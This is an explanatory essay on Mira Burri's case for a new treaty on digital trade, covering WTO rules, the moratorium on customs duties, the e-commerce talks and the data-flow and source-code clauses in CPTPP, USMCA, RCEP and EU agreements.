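# Mira Burri's case for a new treaty on digital trade, and the WTO talks on electronic commerce

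## WTO rules on digital trade and Mira Burri's work on them

Digital trade covers everything that people order or receive across borders by digital means, such as a paperback from a foreign web shop, a software subscription or a streamed film. The World Trade Organization (WTO), a Geneva body with more than 160 members, sets the general rules for trade between states. Governments negotiated most of those rules before the internet was widely used for commerce. Mira Burri, a legal scholar in Switzerland, argues that the WTO needs new rules for an economy that depends on data. Some WTO members opened talks on electronic commerce in 2019 and settled the text of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce in 2024. In March 2026, 66 members decided to bring it into force among themselves.

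Burri has taught at Lucerne since 2016 and became professor of international economic and internet law there in March 2021, according to her University of Lucerne staff page, *Prof. Dr. Mira Burri*. She leads "Trade Law 4.0", a project that the European Research Council funds from 2021 to 2026. With Rodrigo Polanco, she introduced TAPED, Lucerne's dataset of digital trade and data provisions in trade agreements. *Professor Mira Burri*, a profile from the World Trade Institute in Bern, where she worked before Lucerne, lists the bodies she advises as including the WTO, the Swiss economics secretariat, the European Free Trade Association, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the World Economic Forum. She therefore advises the organisation whose negotiations she assesses.

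These are the main works in which she develops her view of WTO law and its alternatives, in order of publication:

- *Digital Trade Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements* (2020, with Polanco), which introduced the dataset
- *Towards a New Treaty on Digital Trade* (2021), in the *Journal of World Trade*
- *What Are Digital Trade and Digital Trade Law?* (2023), a short essay with Anupam Chander of Georgetown University
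- *The Impact of Digitalization on Global Trade Law* (2023), in the *German Law Journal*
- *A WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2023), in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, which she had circulated as a working paper in December 2021
- *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (2024, with Kholofelo Kugler and María Vásquez Callo-Müller), in the *World Trade Review*
- *Regulatory Autonomy in Digital Trade Agreements* (2024), in the *Journal of International Economic Law*
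- *Understanding Digital Economy Agreements as a New Model of Trade Governance* (2025, with Vásquez Callo-Müller and Anja Mesmer)

### How the WTO regulates trade

Three agreements contain most of WTO law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. Under it, each government accepts ceilings on its tariffs, gives up most import quotas and promises not to discriminate. That promise includes most-favoured-nation treatment, the duty to give every WTO member the best treatment given to any country, and national treatment, the duty to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones.

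The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) binds governments more loosely. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies to services in general, with some exemptions. But a government owes national treatment and market access only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, and only within the limits it set there. The third agreement, on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), sets minimum protection for copyright, patents and trademarks.

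Burri describes WTO law as still "pre-internet", with small exceptions such as a tariff agreement on information technology products that its parties updated in 2015, but she considers it relevant to digital trade. A ban on discriminating against foreign suppliers applies whether they deliver by ship or by cable, and Burri acknowledges that such general principles may handle new technology better than tailored rules, which often reflect strong vested interests. This concession bears on her own case for a new treaty on digital trade, which would consist of tailored rules.

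WTO members normally decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes if no member formally objects. One government can therefore block a change that all the others want.

Members can also develop the law by litigating. A government that thinks another has broken the rules can ask for a panel, and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body has not worked since the end of 2019, because the United States refuses to let members fill its vacancies. Kanth (2026), writing in *Trade* for the Third World Network, reported that on 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request from 130 members for the 98th time, and Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* later recorded the hundredth refusal. Governments still bring cases, and on 24 November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests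 dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). But a government that loses can now appeal even though the Appellate Body cannot hear the case, which leaves the ruling unresolved. The United States did so after a panel ruled against credits under its Inflation Reduction Act, according to the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

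New rules can take several legal forms. A multilateral agreement binds all WTO members, as GATT and GATS do. A plurilateral agreement is part of the WTO system but binds only the members that join it; the best-known example is the one on government procurement. A preferential trade agreement is a treaty that two or more states negotiate outside the WTO. WTO law allows its parties to give each other better terms as an exception to most-favoured-nation treatment. Most new rules on digital trade have come through preferential agreements. By the TAPED count, 167 of the 384 that states concluded between 2000 and 2022 contain such rules.

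### What is a streamed film?

A film on a disc is a good, so the importing country may charge a tariff when it passes through customs. When a viewer abroad streams the same film, no object crosses the border, and WTO members have never agreed on how to classify what the viewer receives.

Suppose a government wants to favour domestic films over foreign ones on streaming platforms. If the stream counts as a good, GATT applies, and the government must give foreign films national treatment even if it has made no commitments on film (GATT has an old exception for screen quotas, written for cinemas). If the stream counts as an audiovisual service, GATS applies, and the government is probably free to act, because members have committed themselves least in that sector. If it counts as a computer service, GATS also applies, but many members made far-reaching commitments on computer services, which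 the measure could well breach.

Classifying a film as a computer service is a stretch, but the label is more plausible for other products. Burri's example is online games, which could fit under computer services, value-added telecommunications, entertainment or audiovisual services. In a dispute, an exporter would want the sector with the most commitments, while a government protecting its culture would want the one with the fewest. Physical goods also raise the question of classification. A smartphone is a good at the border, but its owner then uses it for years to buy apps and receive updates.

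Judges settled some of this in *United States – Gambling*, in which Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws kept its companies from taking bets over the internet. The reports that WTO members adopted in April 2005 established that a commitment to let foreigners supply a service across the border covers supply by internet, even if the schedule does not mention the internet. The United States had listed recreational services without excluding gambling, so its ban amounted to a quota of zero. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, a ground that GATS permits, but the defence failed because the United States had not shown that it applied the ban evenly. Another federal statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

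China had opened "sound recording distribution services" to foreign companies, but in a dispute over its restrictions on publications and audiovisual products, it argued that the term meant only physical recordings. The Appellate Body held that the term also covered music distributed online, since the meaning of such general terms can change over time. In 2012 a panel on electronic payments found that card networks' services fell within a category of payment services that China had already listed.

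Burri thinks this route worked fairly well for digital trade but was "hardly sufficient". The cases support both judgments. They show that old commitments can cover new technology, but in each case the judges were interpreting one member's schedule in a dispute about what everyone accepted was a service, so they never had to decide whether digital content is a good. Because the Appellate Body is empty, a government that disliked a ruling on that question could now keep it from taking effect.

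### The Work Programme of 1998

In May 1998, WTO ministers called for a programme to examine all trade-related issues of electronic commerce. The General Council, the body of all members that runs the organisation between ministerial conferences, adopted the *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (1998) that September. Its working definition of electronic commerce, which negotiators used for years, covers any electronic step in the life of a good or service, from production and advertising to sale and delivery.

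The General Council divided the work among four bodies. The councils for services, goods and intellectual property were each to examine how their own agreement applied, and the Committee on Trade and Development was to look at the effects on poorer countries. The services and goods councils were both assigned "classification issues", so the question of whether a download is a good or a service went to both.

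The four bodies were to report by July 1999. Discussion was lively at first and then faded. Jose and Kaukab (2025), in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization*, counted 34 submissions from members between 1998 and 2005, 21 in the next ten years, and 73 between 2016 and 2023. They suspect that submissions fell in the middle period because WTO negotiations were generally paralyzed, though they say the exact reasons are hard to identify.

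Burri judges that the programme produced no results in two decades. She is right about new rules, since members changed no agreement and left the classification question unresolved. But the programme was poorly suited to making rules. Burri and Chander point out that it had no negotiating mandate, and Lohani, Kumar and Mishra, in *E-Commerce Moratorium at WTO*, a paper from an Indian research institute, describe it as exploratory by design. Members could use it to study gaps in the law, but filling them would have taken a separate decision by consensus.

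Burri also doubts that the questions from 1998 are still the right ones, or at least that they are complete. The services council's list included privacy protection, one of the grounds on which GATS lets a government restrict trade. But nobody had yet asked whether governments should have to let data cross their borders, the question at the centre of her argument for a treaty.

### The moratorium on customs duties

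In the WTO's *Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce* (1998), ministers also promised to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". This promise, known as the moratorium, was temporary from the start. Ministers could extend it only by consensus, and it left members' rights under the WTO agreements unchanged.

Members extended the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions in 2001, 2005, 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. Lohani and colleagues note that the conferences at Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 ended without results, which left gaps until 2001 and 2005, although accounts of the WTO often say that every ministerial conference renewed the moratorium.

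Nobody ever defined "electronic transmission", so the promise could cover only the signal that carries a film, or the film as well, and perhaps any service that a supplier delivers online. The definition matters more as trade moves from objects to files. If a buyer downloads a design and 3D-prints it, the printed object would replace an import on which customs could have charged a tariff.

India and South Africa have led the opposition. They object to losing revenue, and even more to losing a tool they might use to protect young digital industries. Supporters, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, answer that duties on data would be costly to administer and would raise prices, and that governments can tax digital sales through value-added tax instead. Opponents reply that many poor countries lack the administration to collect it. Lohani and colleagues report that the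 two sides also cite different estimates of the cost. Work by the United Nations' trade and development body puts it at billions of dollars a year for developing countries, while studies that supporters use put it at less than 0.33 percent of government revenue on average. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because billions spread over many treasuries can be a small share of each, and any estimate depends on what counts as a transmission.

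The renewals became harder to get. In 2022 ministers told the General Council to review the moratorium's scope, definition and impact. At Abu Dhabi in 2024 they extended it only until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024) states that the moratorium and the Work Programme "will expire on that date". According to Jose and Kaukab, no earlier extension had contained such language. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) records that members failed to agree on another extension in March 2026, and the moratorium lapsed.

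### From the 2017 statement to negotiations

By 2017 a large group of members had given up waiting for consensus on new rules. At the ministerial conference in Buenos Aires that December, 71 of them, counting each European Union member state separately, announced that they would begin "exploratory work together toward future WTO negotiations". The WTO's *Joint Statement on Electronic Commerce* (2017) opened participation to every member without committing any of them to a position. The talks took their name, the Joint Statement Initiative, from this document. Australia, Japan and Singapore convened them.

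On 25 January 2019, on the margins of the World Economic Forum in Davos, 76 WTO members confirmed that they would start negotiating. Australia, Japan and Singapore (2019) put these members' share of world trade at over 90 percent. China, which had stayed out in 2017, was the most important newcomer. Cambodia and Guatemala had signed the 2017 statement but did not sign the 2019 one. India, Indonesia and South Africa signed neither, and Nigeria was the only African state to sign either.

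Jose and Kaukab suggest that the launch of the new talks revived discussions in the old programme, because developing countries that opposed the talks became more active in the forum where every member could take part.

In the WTO's *Joint Statement on Electronic Commerce* (2019), the 76 participating members set themselves the goal of "a high standard outcome" with "as many WTO Members as possible". These two aims are in tension, especially since the United States, the European Union and China were all taking part. The statement also did not settle what legal form the outcome would take.

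## Burri's argument for new common rules on data

Burri published *Towards a New Treaty on Digital Trade* early in 2021, two years into the talks. She argued the case at greater length in *A WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, which she revised until 2023, by which time she could compare her ideas with drafts from the negotiators. In the later article, the case for common rules rests on four premises:

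1. Trade now depends on data crossing borders, and states increasingly restrict it.
2. WTO law applies to digital trade, but it leaves old questions open and contains little on data.
3. Preferential trade agreements fill part of the gap, but they form a patchwork.
4. A WTO agreement could give legal certainty, a place to cooperate and fairer terms.

Few people deny that the rules are incomplete. Most of the criticism is about whether a trade treaty is the right way to complete them.

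### Why data flows matter for trade

In lecture slides, Burri (2020) compared data to natural resources and human capital, because much economic activity can no longer take place without data. She was referring to old industries as well as search engines and social networks. A company that sells lifts, for example, may collect readings from its machines in thirty countries and analyse them in one to work out which lifts need repair. If one of those countries requires the readings to be kept on local servers, the company must pay for a second system there or stop offering the service.

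Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process data inside a country. Burri, citing OECD work from 2019, reports that such measures have increased exponentially. She links the rise to governments' wish for "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the data and networks on their territory, and warns that it could seriously endanger a global digital economy.

Her slides also listed privacy and data protection measures, intellectual property measures, censorship and cybersecurity among the new barriers to digital trade. These are very different things. A government that blocks foreign news sites restricts data flows, and so does one that stops hospitals from sending patient records to countries with weak privacy laws. Both impose costs on traders, but a treaty should not necessarily remove both, and negotiators can't work out which restrictions are worth keeping from a count of them,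 however fast it grows.

Fritz and Giardini, who study digital policy in St. Gallen, argue with Simon Evenett that national rules can deter digital trade merely by differing from one another, even if none discriminates against foreigners. A small software company might face a different but reasonable consent rule in each of five markets and decide to enter only two of them. The three researchers find that WTO law and digital trade agreements offer useful directions but do too little about such differences. Their finding supports Burri's first premise, but it also means that a treaty aimed only at protectionism would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

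### What WTO law leaves open

Some of the gaps are old, such as how to classify downloads and the moratorium on customs duties, which is only temporary. Burri's larger complaint is that WTO law deals with data only indirectly, through commitments that governments made on other subjects.

If a government has promised in its GATS schedule to let foreign companies supply data-processing services and then restricts transfers of personal data abroad, a foreign supplier's government might argue that the restriction breaks the promise. The first government could answer that it is protecting privacy, which GATS allows under certain conditions. According to Burri, scholars have debated whether the European Union's data protection law would meet those conditions, given its high standards and its reach beyond Europe. WTO judges have not clarified the test, so neither exporters nor regulators can be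 sure whether such a restriction is allowed.

Other scholars have reached a similar view. *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows in a Data-Driven World* argues that WTO rules curb some restrictions on data flows, but not enough, and that the electronic commerce chapters in preferential agreements are also insufficient. It proposes reforming WTO rules to keep the internet open, give businesses and consumers reason to trust it, and bring in developing countries.

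Burri describes trade law on a numbered scale. Trade Law 2.0 covers the sale of goods and services online, and Trade Law 4.0 regulates an economy based on data. In 2021 she rated the existing rules 1.0 because they date from 1994 and suit physical goods and traditional businesses. She used the scale again in the title of *Trade Law 4.0: Are We There Yet?* (2023).

The numbering makes WTO law sound more obsolete than Burri's own account of its principles and rulings does. The second premise establishes that the law is incomplete. Showing that a new rule would be better than leaving the gap takes a further argument, which is harder to make for data than for, say, electronic signatures.

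### The patchwork of preferential agreements

Governments that could not get new rules at the WTO wrote them into other trade agreements. The United States began in the early 2000s, putting digital trade rules into its agreements with Australia, Chile, Singapore and others. Other countries then used its template in treaties among themselves, such as those between Thailand and Australia and between South Korea and Singapore. By Burri's count, Chile alone has concluded 15 agreements with electronic commerce chapters since 2002. The European Union was late to adopt such rules.

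TAPED, the Lucerne dataset, shows how common these rules have become. Burri gave one set of figures in the Georgetown article and a later set in a book chapter, *Digital Trade*:

| Source | Period | Preferential agreements | With digital trade provisions | With a dedicated chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burri | 2000 to 2022 | 384 | 167 | 109 |
| *Digital Trade* | 2000 to 2023 | 432 | 214 | 122 |

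Between the two rows, the number of agreements with digital provisions rises by 47, and their share rises from 43 to 50 percent. Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler (2024) explain in *Evolution of Digital Trade Law* that they have updated, expanded and modified TAPED since 2021, and most of the difference probably comes from older agreements that they added or coded again. It almost certainly doesn't reflect a surge in a single year, because Burri's earlier article counted fewer than 40 new agreements with such provisions in the five years from 2018 to 2022. The counts are good evidence that digital trade rules are widespread, but comparing one of her papers with another doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

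The counts also combine rules that facilitate digital trade with rules that govern data. Burri separates the two in *Digital Trade Law and Human Rights*.

Facilitation rules make it easier to do online what people used to do on paper. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific Rim countries concluded in 2017, contains typical examples. Its parties may not deny a signature legal validity solely because it is electronic, but they need only try to accept customs forms submitted electronically as equal to paper ones. Governments give up little by agreeing to these rules, and even geopolitical rivals have adopted similar ones. Burri finds some convergence on electronic contracts and signatures, paperless trading, and the ban on customs duties.

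Data governance rules reach further into domestic policy. They include data-flow clauses, which oblige a government to let data move across borders for business purposes, and bans on data localisation. They can affect how a country protects privacy, polices its networks or builds up an industry. Only a small though growing number of agreements contain them, and an agreement without them can still enter the TAPED count because it includes a promise about customs forms. The count of 214 therefore shows how normal digital trade rules have become, but it is very weak evidence of agreement on data.

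New Zealand is an example of a country under several sets of data rules. It belongs to the CPTPP, to a large Asian agreement that includes China, and to a digital economy agreement with Chile and Singapore, and it has a separate treaty with the European Union. A New Zealand company that handles customer data from several of these markets has to work out which treaty governs which transfer. In Burri's account, this is a burden but also useful, because countries that belong to several regimes have to find ways of connecting them, and other governments can watch what happens. She thinks preferential agreements are a good place to experiment with data rules and collect evidence about their effects on society as well as the economy.

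Burri and colleagues observed a sharp rise in negotiations on digital economy agreements, which deal only with digital trade, between January 2020 and November 2023. They also observed that states that had not traditionally led in this field were becoming involved.

### Has trade law gone too far ahead?

Burri treats the preferential agreements as a possible foundation for a WTO agreement. If they are badly designed, a WTO agreement based on them would extend their flaws to more countries. She raises this concern in *Cross-Border Data Flows and Privacy in Global Trade Law* (2023), which examines whether trade law has moved too fast and intruded too deeply on national privacy laws, which develop far more slowly.

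The difference in speed matters because trade commitments are hard to undo. A parliament can amend a privacy law when a new practice turns out to be harmful. But if the government has promised a dozen partners not to restrict data flows, the amendment must fit within the exceptions to that promise, and the negotiators who wrote those exceptions may not have foreseen the practice.

In 2021 New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that hears Māori claims against the government, examined the CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter. As Burri recounts, it concluded that the chapter created significant risks for Māori interests, and that relying on the treaty's exceptions fell short of the government's duty to actively protect those interests. The finding concerned risk, since no dispute had yet tested the exceptions, but it still counts against the idea that a general exception will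 cover whatever the negotiators overlooked.

Kristina Irion, who has written with Burri on European data policy, goes further than her. In 2023, Irion and her colleagues argued that governments should keep data privacy out of trade law altogether. Burri wants safeguards for non-economic values, and she admits that little is known about how the existing ones work in practice.

Her later article in *Trade, Law and Development*, *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law*, is broader in scope. Burri starts with privacy, then discusses freedom of speech, and then development, which scholars of digital trade and human rights have explored less. She aims to better connect digital trade law and human rights law.

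### Making privacy laws compatible

Burri wants a WTO agreement to do more than guarantee free data flows. Under a clause that does only that, governments must let data move unless they can justify stopping it. A country then has to defend its privacy law, and trade judges may end up deciding whether the law is necessary. Governments could instead make their privacy systems compatible first, so that they have less reason to stop the data.

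Burri lists several ways to do this, taken from other researchers' recommendations to the G20 group of large economies. For example, suppose a Swiss clinic wants a company in Singapore to analyse patient scans.

- Under a mutual recognition agreement, Switzerland and Singapore would each accept the other's system of protection, or its approval of particular companies, as good enough for the transfer.
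- If both countries based their laws on the same international standard, the company could follow one set of requirements instead of two.
- Switzerland could recognise that Singapore's law, or a national certification scheme there, gives comparable protection. The Singapore company would earn a certificate or "trustmark" at home, and the clinic could rely on it.

She also allows for other methods of securing transfers. All of them address the problem that Evenett, Fritz and Giardini describe, because they reduce the cost of different laws without requiring every country to adopt the same one. They also need regulators who trust one another and have the staff to check that the protection is real, which a treaty can't supply by itself. Mutual recognition is easiest between countries whose laws are already similar, so it may help least where laws differ most. Burri acknowledges that such mechanisms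 are difficult to put into practice, and she regrets that the WTO negotiators had not meaningfully explored them.

### Would a WTO agreement help?

Burri's working paper of December 2021 already argued that a WTO agreement could resolve open questions, provide a platform for cooperation, and ensure "legal certainty and equity". Each of these benefits faces a different difficulty.

The most straightforward argument for common rules is legal certainty. One text for many countries would spare companies some of the work of comparing treaties. But a treaty can provide certainty and still be unwise. In *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy* (2021), Gregory Shaffer, an American scholar of trade law, argues for caution and, in the words of the subtitle, "modesty and resilience". Writing fixed rules for a technology that is still changing means guessing at its effects, and a wrong guess is hard to correct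 once it is in a treaty.

Burri largely agrees. She writes that connecting national and international rules will take time to experiment and "a certain level of humility" from policymakers, a point she credits to Shaffer. She also concedes that nobody fully understands the effects of the far-reaching data rules now in force. Scholars also disagree about how to classify data. Some separate personal data from company data, while others add categories for metadata and for information that machines send one another. A rule that treats all data alike is likely to be too strict for some kinds and too loose for others.

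Burri describes trade negotiations as opaque, top-down and dominated by states, with lobbyists influencing them while other affected groups have no proper part. She therefore thinks trade venues are probably not suited to regulating every question of data governance. This is a large concession from someone who wants a trade agreement on the subject. It leaves some of the work to the WTO and the rest to other institutions, but she doesn't say precisely how to divide it.

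Fairness is the most disputed benefit. In a preferential negotiation, a small country often faces a large partner that arrives with a finished template. At the WTO, a small country can at least join with others in the same position. Burri also argues that governments would lose the WTO's dispute settlement and its ambition of global equity if they moved digital trade into a separate treaty outside the organisation.

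Critics concerned with development see little equity in the proposed rules. In *Digital Trade Rules* (2020), a paper for Germany's Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, Deborah James calls them a "disastrous new constitution" for the world economy, made by and for big technology companies. The comparison has some force because trade commitments bind later governments. A country that accepts a ban on data localisation can no longer require foreign platforms to use local data centres, even if a later government thinks doing so would help start a domestic industry. In *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, Gautami Govindrajan and Ayushi Singh urged caution about what the WTO talks offered the developing world. Their article appeared in *Trade and Technology* (2021), a journal issue that also included an article by Burri on digital transformation as the start of a new era for trade law.

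The disagreement is about whether a poorer country has more reason to want open data flows or the freedom to favour its own companies. Open data flows help it now if its companies mainly need cheap foreign software and customers abroad. It may want the freedom to favour them for a while if it hopes to build competitors to the foreign suppliers, though localisation can also raise local businesses' costs without producing a competitor. The answer surely differs from country to country, which is a reason to be wary of one strict rule for everyone.

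Burri mentions James's view only in a footnote, calling it "particularly outspoken". She responds to the development critique mainly by asking for a different agreement, one that contains safeguards and makes it easier for developing and least developed countries to take part. The talks fell far short of that second condition at the start, when Nigeria was the only African participant. In June 2022 the conveners launched a programme to help poorer members build the skills and institutions they would need. The programme could help these countries use the rules, but it does not replace a role in writing them.

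These concessions lead Burri to defend a "light" agreement as "a step in the right direction". She argues that rules on some issues would be better than none and would show that WTO members can still produce results. Citing the trade scholar Robert Wolfe, she adds that even soft commitments help governments learn, partly by naming an issue and putting it on the agenda. She also suggests that a thin agreement might be better than a deep one modelled on the CPTPP by a club of like-minded states, because governments would keep more freedom while the evidence comes in. Her argument is persuasive for facilitation rules. It is less persuasive given her first premise, because an agreement that avoids data flows leaves the restrictions on them in place.

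### How far her position has moved

Burri's emphasis has changed since 2020. Her slides from November of that year listed privacy measures as trade barriers, next to a warning about digital protectionism. By 2023 she was asking whether trade had trumped data protection. In 2024 she published *Regulatory Autonomy in Digital Trade Agreements*, an article on states' freedom to make their own rules, and the human rights article followed. CORDIS's *Trade Law for the Data-Driven Economy*, a European Commission list of her project's publications, lists Kholofelo Kugler as her co-author on *Regulatory Autonomy*.

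Burri still wants common rules at the WTO, but she has become more explicit about how much of data governance they should leave alone. *Data Flows and Global Trade Law* (Burri, 2021) already described data flows as both essential to the economy and a challenge to state sovereignty and individual rights, and a 2017 article of hers had "the pitfalls of legal adaptation" in its title. According to her University of Lucerne page, she and María Vásquez Callo-Müller also wrote a report on developing countries and digital trade in March 2026 for the Geneva mission of Japan, one of the three conveners of the talks.

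## Data-flow clauses and why the talks left them out

A data-flow clause requires a government to let companies send data across its borders, and a ban on data localisation forbids it to require local storage or processing. A country can breach one without breaching the other. For example, if it requires every company to keep a copy of its accounts on a local server but lets other copies leave, it breaches only the ban on localisation. The company can still send the data abroad, but it has to pay for the local server.

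Of 432 preferential agreements, *Digital Trade* counts 49 with rules on data flows and 32 that ban data localisation. How much a government gives up by signing such an agreement depends mostly on the exceptions. Some require the government to convince a panel of judges that its restriction is justified, while a self-judging exception lets the government decide that itself.

### One health-records law under five agreements

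Suppose a country requires private clinics to store patients' records on servers within its borders, citing privacy. A foreign company that stores these records in a data centre abroad must build a second one or lose its customers, and the company's government complains. The outcome depends on which agreement the two countries share.

| Agreement | Main articles | Who decides whether the law is necessary? | Can another state challenge it? |
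|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | 14.11 (data flows), 14.13 (localisation) | A panel | Yes |
| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) | 19.11 (data flows), 19.12 (localisation) | A panel | Yes, with better chances |
| EU model | 2 and 6 of the EU's 2018 proposal to Australia | Mostly the state itself | Yes, with poor chances |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) | 12.14 (localisation), 12.15 (data flows) | The state itself | Not before a panel |
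| E-Commerce Agreement | None | Nobody, since the law breaks no rule | Only under older WTO commitments |

The example concerns private clinics because most of these agreements largely exclude information held by or on behalf of a government. They might not cover a law on public hospitals' records at all.

The CPTPP's clauses reflect American aims, although the United States withdrew before the other countries concluded the treaty. Each member must let companies from other members send data abroad, including personal data, when their business requires it. The records law breaks the ban on localisation, and also breaks the data-flow clause if it forbids copies from leaving the country. The country that passed the law can invoke the exception, but must show that the law serves a legitimate public policy objective, does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade barrier, and restricts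 transfers no more than the objective requires.

Privacy would surely count as a legitimate objective. The dispute would be over the last condition, because the complaining government could argue that encryption and regular audits protect records just as well in a foreign data centre. Burri notes that governments have found the similar tests in GATT and GATS "extremely hard to pass". The CPTPP's test is also less certain because, unlike GATT and GATS, it doesn't list the objectives that can justify a restriction.

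The USMCA replaced the older North American trade agreement, and its data rules are stricter. A footnote to the data-flow exception excludes measures that treat transfers differently solely because they cross a border, if this puts foreign service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The records law does roughly this. The exception applies only to the data-flow clause, and the ban on localisation has no exception of its own, so the home state would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions.

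The USMCA is more explicit than the CPTPP about privacy, however. It names principles such as limits on collecting and using personal data, which Burri thinks may go beyond American law. The CPTPP requires only some legal framework, and a footnote accepts laws that merely enforce companies' voluntary promises. Burri reads this as putting trade ahead of privacy.

The EU treats privacy as a fundamental right. Its recent agreements with New Zealand and Chile, like its proposal to Australia, ban localisation measures but let each party adopt the privacy safeguards "it deems appropriate", including rules on sending personal data abroad. The home state would therefore have a strong defence, though a weaker one if the complaining government could show that the measure's real purpose was to attract business to local data centres. Even then, the home state could point to a general right to regulate,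 with an open-ended list of aims that includes public health.

The European Commission also decides by itself, outside the EU's treaties, which countries protect data adequately, and it can revoke these decisions. When Burri wrote, Chile had a trade agreement with the EU but no adequacy decision.

RCEP, which China signed in 2020 with fourteen other Asian and Pacific countries, contains both a data-flow clause and a ban on localisation. But a footnote lets the state that adopts a measure decide whether its policy makes the measure necessary. If that state invokes its essential security interests instead, the other parties may not dispute the measure. Disputes over electronic commerce also fall outside RCEP's general procedure. Under Article 12.17, a government can ask for consultations but cannot take its complaint to a panel.

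The WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024), the text of the E-Commerce Agreement that the conveners circulated, contains neither clause, so the home state has nothing to justify. Article 25 would protect many privacy laws in any case. It covers limits on data transfers, provided that the country's law offers a generally available way to send data abroad. The EU and the United Kingdom had used almost the same wording in their trade agreement. A law that banned all transfers of records abroad might fail this condition, but that would matter only if members later added a data-flow clause.

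The complaining government could still bring a case under GATS if the home state had opened data processing to foreign suppliers. The home state would then have to rely on the privacy exception in GATS, not the new one, because Article 3 and its footnote leave older WTO obligations unchanged.

### Source code

Many of the same treaties protect source code, the instructions that programmers write. Under Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a government may not demand access to the code of mass-market software as a condition for its sale or use. The clause protects companies' trade secrets, and Burri sees it partly as a reaction to Chinese demands to inspect foreign software. It does not cover custom-made programs or software for critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 of the USMCA adds algorithms, which it defines broadly as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result".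 That could include much of what a regulator would need to see to check how an AI system reaches its decisions, so the exceptions matter. The USMCA lets regulators require code for a specific investigation. Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and bodies that protect public safety online. The digital economy agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore has no source code clause, and on AI its parties agree only to promote ethical governance frameworks.

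### What the largest members proposed

In April 2019, the United States sent the WTO talks their most far-reaching proposal. It combined the USMCA's digital chapter with a new agreement between the United States and Japan. It included the data-flow clause, the ban on localisation and the protection of source code, and also covered financial services. Its privacy terms were less demanding than the USMCA's, since they left out the data protection principles and accepted voluntary schemes.

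The EU also proposed rules on data flows, localisation and source code, with its usual safeguards for privacy. Burri found it surprising that the EU proposed such rules, because it had only recently begun to put them in its own treaties.

China was one of the most active participants, with six submissions and a revision, but it wanted the talks to focus on goods ordered online and the related payment and delivery services. It would not negotiate on data flows or promise to refrain from localisation, and it asked for "more exploratory discussions" first. It proposed that members take whatever measures on personal information they consider appropriate and necessary.

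RCEP shows that China can accept a data-flow clause if it can decide for itself when exceptions apply, and the EU can accept one if it keeps control over privacy. A clause acceptable to both would have left each government so much discretion that companies could hardly have relied on it. The conveners faced the same difficulty. They called a provision on data flows "key to an ambitious and commercially meaningful outcome", but they also advised leaving governments some policy space so that members would adopt it. By December 2022 the draft still contained alternative versions with no common ground, and participants had not agreed on what a "flow of data" was.

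In the Georgetown article, Burri warned that some of the exceptions the EU and China preferred were "in essence unilateral self-judging exemptions". Because exceptions might apply across the whole agreement, she doubted that parties could enforce any of its provisions, and unenforceable provisions would defeat the aim of legal certainty. Her warning is convincing for data flows, where a government could nearly always cite privacy or security. It is less convincing for electronic signatures, since few governments would need a security exception to refuse one.

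### The American reversal

In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting its own proposals on data flows, localisation and source code. *Digital Trade*, citing the trade publication *Inside US Trade*, reports that the United States wanted to safeguard "policy space" while it rethought digital trade. The chapter calls the announcement rather surprising, since the country had promoted such clauses for years. Jose and Kaukab write that the withdrawal led negotiators to remove the data provisions.

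Even without the American reversal, the talks might not have produced a data-flow clause. Burri had judged one unlikely months earlier, while the American proposal still stood, and China's objections did not depend on the American position. The reversal removed the main advocate of strict rules and ended an argument the participants had failed to settle in four years. Burri was right about the outcome but did not foresee that the United States would change its position.

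The United States also declined to support the finished text in July 2024, along with eight other participants. Its stated concern was the security exception. According to Jose and Kaukab, it appears to want one that is entirely self-judging and that no other member can challenge at the WTO. RCEP already gives its parties something close to that. Such an exception would weaken the data clauses the United States had asked for, which were the strictest of any country's.

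### Burri's forecast and the text of July 2024

Burri followed the drafts until the spring of 2023. She reported eight articles as agreed, because the conveners had announced them in December 2021, and called three other topics "doable". She was uncertain about source code and about market access for services, and considered rules on data flows and localisation unlikely. Negotiations on several other topics were continuing, and she made no firm prediction about them.

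| Topic | Burri's assessment | Text of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signatures and contracts | Agreed | Binding, unless domestic law provides otherwise (Articles 5 and 6) |
| Paperless trading | Agreed | Binding for customs forms, with exceptions; encouraged for other agencies' forms (Article 8) |
| Consumer protection and spam | Agreed | Binding duty to have measures against fraud and spam (Articles 14 and 15) |
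| Transparency | Agreed | Binding duty to publish relevant measures (Article 18) |
| Open government data | Agreed | Encouraged (Article 12) |
| Open internet access | Agreed | Benefits recognised, no duty to act (Article 13) |
| Electronic transactions framework | Doable, then agreed in 2022 | Encouraged (Article 4) |
| Cybersecurity | Doable, then agreed in 2022 | Encouraged (Article 17) |
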